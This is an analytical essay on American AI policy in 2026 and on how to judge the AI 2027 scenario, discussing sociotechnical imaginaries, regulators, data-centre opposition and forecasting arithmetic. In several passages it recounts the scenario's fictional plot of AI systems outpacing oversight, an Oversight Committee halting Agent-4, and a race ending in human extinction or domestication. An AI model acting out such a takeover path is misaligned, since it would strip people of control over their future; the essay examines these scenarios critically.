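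Agencies have been slow to adopt the new term. The White House web page that carries the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), has a menu item called "Lead the World in AI". More than two months later, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still said AI, although Trump had called people who avoided the new term "the enemy". Trump told reporters that month that the technology was "not artificial, it's super", and that it might sometimes be "too super".

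Jasanoff describes imaginaries as durable and contrasts them with "mere ideas and fashions", in a passage quoted in Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a name change that isn't durable yet, because a later president could reverse it with one signature. A law would be better evidence of durability, and Trump has asked Congress for one. The article's headline places the order after his renaming of a gulf and a lake, so the order may reveal more about his habits than about a national vision of AI.

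There is no evidence that the scenarios led to the order. Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*, but the word "superintelligence" was already common in the industry. Meta had named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. The order also erases the distinction between ordinary AI and superintelligence, which the scenarios depend on. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and transforms the world. Under the order's terminology, a spam filter probably already counts as Super Intelligence. An official who followed the order's wording exactly would struggle to describe Plan A, which delays superintelligence while ordinary AI stays in use.

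### An accord among companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed the same day, has more substance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026, Axios) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The document is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

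A vague pledge can become an institution if officials attach dates and duties to it, and this has begun to happen. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. If those deadlines hold, the accord will do more than the renaming to stabilise the vision.

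The accord also reflects a view of who should be in charge. In the American nuclear imaginary, containing the danger was the state's job, but in September 2026 Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A *Newsweek* commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), objected that morality is a poor tool for regulating such a powerful technology. The accord still leaves room for later "laws or regulations", so the older idea of the state as regulator has not disappeared.

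### Who performs the vision?

The signing was a public performance, with the heads of the leading companies around one table while the President compared the page being signed to a constitution. The White House has since launched a competition for children to explore "super intelligence". The competition resembles a performance in Rwanda in which schoolchildren acted out how computers would transform their lives.

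Scenario writers perform their visions on a smaller scale, through tabletop exercises, podcasts and interviews. The Plan A team has also discussed its plan with policymakers, but a private briefing isn't a public performance. Testimony at a legislative hearing is a stronger kind of performance because it goes on the record and hostile members can ask questions. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios, in discussing the plan, that it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. His remark suggests that the plan's vision did not yet have the government's support.

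*The Compulsory Imaginary* gives performance more weight than the rest of the definition. Barkett argues that a chief executive's essay helps create the imaginary as well as expressing it. He relies on three features of imaginaries: they tell people how they ought to live, institutions keep enacting them, and they make human choices look natural. Public agreement is not one of the three, so a company with enough publicity could almost meet his criteria by itself. His conclusion that the essays are attempts to establish an imaginary is safer than treating the AGI vision as an established one.

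### How strictly do researchers apply the definition?

The word "imaginary" has spread much faster than careful use of it. Hendriks and colleagues narrowed their search to 612 journal articles and then dropped half, mainly because those articles mentioned sociotechnical imaginaries only in passing. They don't consider the dropped articles shallow, since many relied on other theories. But a citation count would greatly overstate how many researchers had tested a vision against the definition.

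Some of the 306 articles the reviewers kept use terms like "sociotechnical visions" or "technovisions", and the reviewers ask whether such terms all name the same thing. Fewer than ten of the studies are historical. Most examine events from the 2000s and 2010s, when it was too early to tell whether a vision would last, although durability is supposed to be part of what separates an imaginary from a fashion. The articles also run only to the end of 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A scholar's use of the label "imaginary" for the AGI vision is therefore weak evidence that it is one.

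An expectation and an imaginary can also exist side by side, as in the research that Hendriks and colleagues cite on "Industry 4.0", a German programme to connect factories digitally. Trade associations told firms they needed it for efficiency and new business, which was an expectation. There was also a broader vision of Germany's industrial future, which was the imaginary. Investors who have committed trillions of dollars to data centres may likewise hold an expectation without sharing an imaginary. A pension fund that buys a share of a data centre may expect rent and have no opinion on what society should become. The spending is evidence that investors take AI seriously, but not that they share the companies' vision of the future.

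### Vanguard visions

For now, "vanguard vision" describes the AGI vision better than "imaginary" does. The term refers to a future that only a small leading group has adopted. Stephen Hilgartner introduced it in 2015 after studying the early promoters of synthetic biology. A vanguard vision can grow into an imaginary, but many never do.

A vanguard can win over experts without its vision becoming a shared imaginary. Hendriks and colleagues summarise a Swedish example from Christiansen and Carton's (2021) study of negative emissions technologies, which remove carbon dioxide from the air. The vision had strong support from technical experts and some policymakers, but it did not catch on with Swedish society and never became an imaginary. Christiansen and Carton conclude that technical, political and public acceptance don't come in a fixed order, and that a vision can have two of them without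 the third.

The AGI vision in America is in a similar position, since companies, investors and a president support it but the public is doubtful. AI companies have the advantage that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, whereas few Swedes would ever have to use a carbon-removal plant. People can come to depend on a company's products without accepting its vision of the future, and the company may then no longer need their agreement to pursue it.

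### Origins, embedding, resistance, extension

Jasanoff describes four phases of an imaginary. It originates with an individual or a small elite, becomes embedded in things and institutions, meets resistance, and extends to new places. TORCH's *Dreaming Ideas into the World*, from an Oxford humanities centre, follows Cecil Rhodes's vision through several of them. At 24, Rhodes dreamed of bringing what he called the uncivilised world under British rule, and he and his followers overcame opposition as they built the idea into institutions and the land.

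The AGI vision has clear origins in I. J. Good's 1965 paper and the small circles that developed his idea. It is now in the embedding phase, and data centres embed it more than vocabulary does. Hendriks and colleagues describe how IBM and Cisco promoted the "smart city" with a story in which technology would solve an urban crisis. AI companies tell a similar story about disease, poverty and competition with China.

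Resistance is also well under way. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions for lifting the ban as in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. More than 100,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon. The month before, one protester had gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and others outside Google DeepMind's in London. Employees of the AI companies have since joined the resistance with their appeal to Washington.

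The resistance with the most practical effect may come from people who never mention superintelligence. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion in American projects that communities had helped to block or delay between late March and June 2025. Residents usually object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. By September 2026, according to *Newsweek*, a nationwide backlash was forcing candidates into an unfamiliar political position. Residents can slow the embedding of the vision even if they have no view of AGI, much as the residents of Buan hampered South Korea's nuclear plans by refusing a waste site.

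Officials have noticed the opposition. Politico, which Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes, described the new name as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". But opponents have been better at saying what they reject than at agreeing on an alternative. In a dispute over coal power that Hendriks and colleagues cite, opponents put forward their own vision of a fair and democratic move to cleaner energy. DAIR's community research and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy could be starting points for a similar vision for AI, though a coalition that runs from Bannon to critics of corporate power would struggle to agree on either.

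The four phases didn't occur in order in AGI's history. This supports Carrigan, who had already said he wanted to criticise the sequence. Doubt was part of the vision from its origin, since Good's paper required the machine to be docile, and warnings have continued ever since. Some of the people who spread the vision also lead the resistance to it.

Extension has hardly begun, because the order binds only the American executive branch. People who adopt a vision also change it. Hendriks and colleagues describe how Britain, Portugal and Singapore adopted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's model of innovation. Britain concentrated it at Cambridge, Portugal spread it across a national network, and Singapore used it to build global alliances. Governments that want AI for farming or public services could likewise adopt American AI models without the race to superintelligence.

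Scenarios can also change as they spread. CASTAC describes a Dutch planning approach in Vietnam that relied on experts to keep adapting plans as conditions changed. One scenario matched the form of development that the government was widely believed to prefer, and the exercise ended up confirming the already dominant vision. The same could happen to *AI 2027*. An official who already believes in a race with China can find the stolen model, the two-month gap and the fear of losing in it, and stop reading before the ending.

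## Do the values in a scenario count against its forecast?

Readers can't tell whether a forecast is good just from knowing what its writers value. People often read critics of *AI 2027* as arguing that nobody should believe its dates because it assumes a race, puts a company in charge and ignores most of the world. Few critics say this outright, but *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, an article in the newsletter Future Scouting, comes close. It objects that the scenario reduces world politics to a rivalry between two countries and overlooks cooperation and regulation, and concludes that it is unfit to guide serious policy.

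The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. Suppose a man who detests his neighbour reports that the neighbour's roof is on fire. His dislike may explain why he was watching the roof, but it has no bearing on whether the roof is burning.

Origins do affect how far a claim should move someone who can't check it:

odds after hearing a claim = odds before × (chance of hearing it if true ÷ chance of hearing it if false)

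Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AGI will arrive by some date. An impartial forecaster would predict its arrival 60 percent of the time if it were going to happen and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. Hearing that prediction triples the listener's odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. If an executive would make the same prediction 90 percent of the time in either case, hearing it leaves the odds at 1 to 4. Discovering the executive's motive therefore removes a reason to believe the prediction but doesn't give the listener a reason to disbelieve it.

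Values and forecasts can also vary separately. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may act differently because they have different goals, constraints and tolerance for risk. They also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations with the same data often disagree about when AGI will come. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both thought superintelligence could arrive by 2030, though he wanted America to race and they wanted it to slow down.

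A reading for values would probably have missed one of the weakest points in the scenario's forecast. Future Scouting describes an analysis by Titotal, who writes on LessWrong, of the model behind the dates. In the model, each doubling of the length of task AI can complete takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Titotal objected that the team had neither justified the 10 percent nor allowed for uncertainty about it.

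The forecast depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months. With a 5 percent reduction they take 80 months, and with 15 percent about 27. Someone with the opposite politics could also have chosen 10 percent.

### Leaving someone out is a prediction

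Values can still make a forecast wrong, because they affect whom the writers leave out. A scenario that gives regulators no role implies that they won't change the outcome, and events can prove that false.

*AI 2027* makes such a claim openly in a footnote to its February 2027 chapter. The footnote gives reasons why Congress or the courts can't stop OpenBrain: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." It adds that the White House can help by preempting state legislation, which suggests that the states might otherwise hinder the company.

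A reader can test whether an omission matters by picking something the scenario describes, such as who leads, how fast AI improves or which models the public can use, and asking whether the missing actor changed it. It isn't enough that the actor was active. The table applies this test to four actors that play a small part in the scenario or none.

| Actor | Part in the scenario | What they did by December 2026 | Did it change anything the scenario describes? |
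|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Little power over OpenBrain outside the White House | Investigated OpenAI and Anthropic; the government restricted one model | It changed which model the public could use, but not the pace of research, as far as anyone outside can tell |
| Voters and opponents of data centres | Voters are angry, and nobody fights a local data centre | Blocked or delayed some projects | Probably where and when companies build, but not yet who leads |
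| Company employees | Leak a memo and protect their chief executive | Asked Washington to help plan a slowdown | No |
| Makers of open-weight models | Prompt one release in early 2026, then disappear | Stayed fairly close behind the leaders | Not yet, but the reason for dropping them looks weaker |

A "no" on the test by December 2026 supports the writers only weakly, because the footnote and most of the plot are about 2027.

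### Regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The investigation became public on 30 September, the day after both companies signed the White House accord. Walker (2026) linked it to scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

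Two weeks later, Curi (2026) broke the news of subpoenas in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and the agency confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each subpoena was 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its stock market listing to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

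If the FTC does force such a change, the footnote will look wrong, but so far there is no public sign of one. Condon's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that a group of states also began investigating OpenAI in June, days after the company filed for its own listing. OpenAI went on releasing stronger models. Investigations often take years, and some end without changing much. AllSides' *FTC opens inquiry into Big Tech AI investments* (2024) describes an earlier inquiry into the deals of five companies, including these two, and investment in AI has grown enormously since.

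One government action had an immediate effect. AllSides lists a headline from 15 June 2026 reporting that Anthropic had pulled its Mythos 5 model from the public after the government restricted its use over a "security threat". The scenario includes a similar event, but there OpenBrain itself decides to keep Agent-2 from the public.

Restricting public use doesn't stop a company from using a model for its own research. It could also widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders know, which drives the plot in 2027. The case also fits the footnote if the restriction came from the executive branch, which the writers consider the only branch that could stop OpenBrain. The FTC may not be an independent check, since Curi treats the agency's demands as part of the administration's focus on Anthropic.

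### Voters and neighbours

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely American voters by asking them to choose between opposing statements about AI (*Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI*, 2026). More than eight in ten backed human oversight, rejected careless development and wanted companies held accountable for harm. The institute campaigns for these positions, and the choice of statements can affect the answers. In any case, the public in the scenario is also hostile, and a poll can't refute the scenario's claim that this hostility has little effect until late 2027.

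People who fight data centres are a better test, because they obstruct something OpenBrain needs. In September 2027 a shortage of computing power for experiments is the main limit on its research. The scenario also has the world's AI computing power doubling in about a year, so it is possible to estimate what a shortfall would cost. If opponents permanently remove a share *s* of a company's computing power, the company reaches any given level later than planned by

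delay in months = 12 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s))

A 3 percent loss causes a delay of about two weeks, and a 10 percent loss causes a delay of 1.8 months, which is nearly as long as the two-month lead over DeepCent that OpenBrain's leaders refuse to risk. American protesters wouldn't slow DeepCent, so the delay would reduce that lead.

It's uncertain how much investment opponents have actually prevented. They helped to block or delay $98 billion in projects in 2025, roughly 3 percent of the $3 trillion that five big companies have committed, but the two figures cover different periods and kinds of spending. A company can also move a blocked project to another county without reducing its total investment. Opponents would have to win often, in many places, to change the scenario's dates. But blocking projects is a direct way to do so, and the scenario doesn't mention these opponents.

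### Employees

Employees play a different role in the scenario from the one they have played so far in reality. In the story, one person leaks a memo and OpenBrain's staff defend their boss. Nolan reported a real appeal to Washington by more than 1,200 people at four competing companies, made 15 months before the scenario's leak.

Nothing suggests that companies have slowed down in response. The White House accord two months later does not set a slower pace, and there is no evidence that the employees' appeal led to it.

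The scenario also gives a reason to expect such people to lose influence. When OpenBrain pushes out staff who sympathise with AI safety, this does the company little harm because AI does so much of the work. Real employees have more leverage as long as their companies can't easily replace them, so their appeal may have come at a better time than the fictional leak.

### Open weights and close rivals

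In the scenario, several models match OpenBrain's older public model by early 2026, including an open-weight model, whose published weights let anyone download and run it. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. This was a reasonable forecast, since Chinese companies, several of which publish their models, stayed fairly close to the American leaders in 2026.

After that, the scenario leaves out the makers of these models, which is harder to defend. In July 2027 outside testers find that a modified Agent-3-mini can give amateurs detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. Officials think the model could destroy civilisation if terrorists obtained its weights, but OpenBrain keeps them on its own servers. If open-weight developers were six months behind, a comparable model would be free to download by January 2028, when OpenBrain's researchers in the slowdown ending are still working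 on Safer-2 and Safer-3. The Oversight Committee couldn't shut that model down as it could Agent-4, because people would already have copies.

The writers might reply that OpenBrain's AIs are improving so quickly that followers would fall much further behind. They could also say that by then China has merged its best researchers into DeepCent, which would have strong reason to keep its weights secret. The first reply depends on how fast AI can speed up its own development, and the second on a nationalisation that, as far as anyone outside China can tell, has not begun.

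OpenBrain's American competitors are the clearest case of actors whose small part turned out to need to be larger. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year. It therefore gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind, where the group had previously put competitors three to nine months behind. The change matters to the plot because a committee that stopped one company's best model would gain little if two others were about to match it.

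### Cause, consequence and choice

A scenario can leave out a cause, a consequence or a choice, and critics often treat all three as the same fault.

A missing cause is an actor or event that would have changed what happens, such as a close rival. A missing consequence is an effect on people left out of the story. If AI replaced call-centre workers in the Philippines, their lives would change, but Agent-4 would probably still arrive in September 2027. A missing choice is something that people could have decided differently. Diplomats in the scenario discuss a treaty and, in the slowdown ending, a joint laboratory, so Marcus isn't quite right that working with China "is never even considered". But neither ending shows what would have happened if the two governments had agreed to slow down together before superintelligence arrived.

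Only a missing cause damages a forecast. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe. It might be 5 percent if the government imposes a safety rule and 25 percent if it doesn't, with a one-in-four chance that it will:

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%

The 20 percent figure is a good forecast, but it is almost useless to the official deciding whether to impose the rule, who needs the other two numbers. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point and recommend forecasting what would happen under different policies. Leaving out a choice therefore matters much more when the reader is Vice President Vance than when the reader only wants to know what is likely. Leaving out consequences also matters more to officials, because a government that knew only when Agent-4 would arrive would not know whom to help.

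A consequence can later become a cause. In the scenario, AI takes up 2.5 percent of American generating capacity by the end of 2026, and nobody worries about electricity bills. In reality, residents did worry, and some helped to stop data centres. Looking for people whom a story ignores is therefore a good way to find causes that its writers missed, though each possible cause still has to pass the test.

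Marcus raises a different problem. He argues that a story so full of conflict between the United States and China will encourage hawks in both countries to give more money and power to the companies racing fastest. If so, publishing the scenario made the race it predicted more likely. That harm would count against the decision to publish, but it would also make the forecast look better.

### One path among many

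The scenario's writers have replies to complaints about what they left out. They present the story as one path among many, offer prizes for rival scenarios, and invite critics to start a new branch wherever the story first goes wrong. They would also like Anthropic and OpenAI to write ten-page scenarios of their own.

These replies work well against the charge that the story leaves out other choices, since no single story can include them all, but less well against the charge that it omits a cause. The writers call the story their best guess, and a best guess has to include the people who are likely to change the outcome. The group's newer story about close rivals answers that objection better than the prizes do, because it corrects the omission.

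Readers don't always treat *AI 2027* as one path among many. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio did, in a recommendation it quotes, writing that nobody has a crystal ball but such scenarios can help people notice important questions. Rodriguez and Cox mention both endings, but Future Scouting describes the outcome as either extinction or the reduction of humanity to something like domesticated animals. Both of those outcomes come from the race ending, so this description leaves out the ending in which people keep control. When the group's estimates moved later, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* treated the story as an event scheduled for a fixed date. The headline was partly a joke, but the scenario's writers added a note about their title in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings", so they evidently thought people were misreading it.

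Scenario writers sometimes encourage readers to treat a scenario as more than one possibility among many. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Thomas Larsen said that "we're currently on track for this really scary status quo", which describes where events are heading unless somebody intervenes. All of this evidence comes from people who wrote or spoke publicly about the scenario, which most of its millions of readers did not do.

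Writing a rival scenario takes months, but disputing an omission can be much quicker. For example, the footnote about Congress and the courts implies that a court, legislature or regulator outside the White House is unlikely to delay the release or training of a leading American model by at least 30 days before the end of 2027. Anyone who disagrees can publish a probability now, and readers can check in about a year who was closer.
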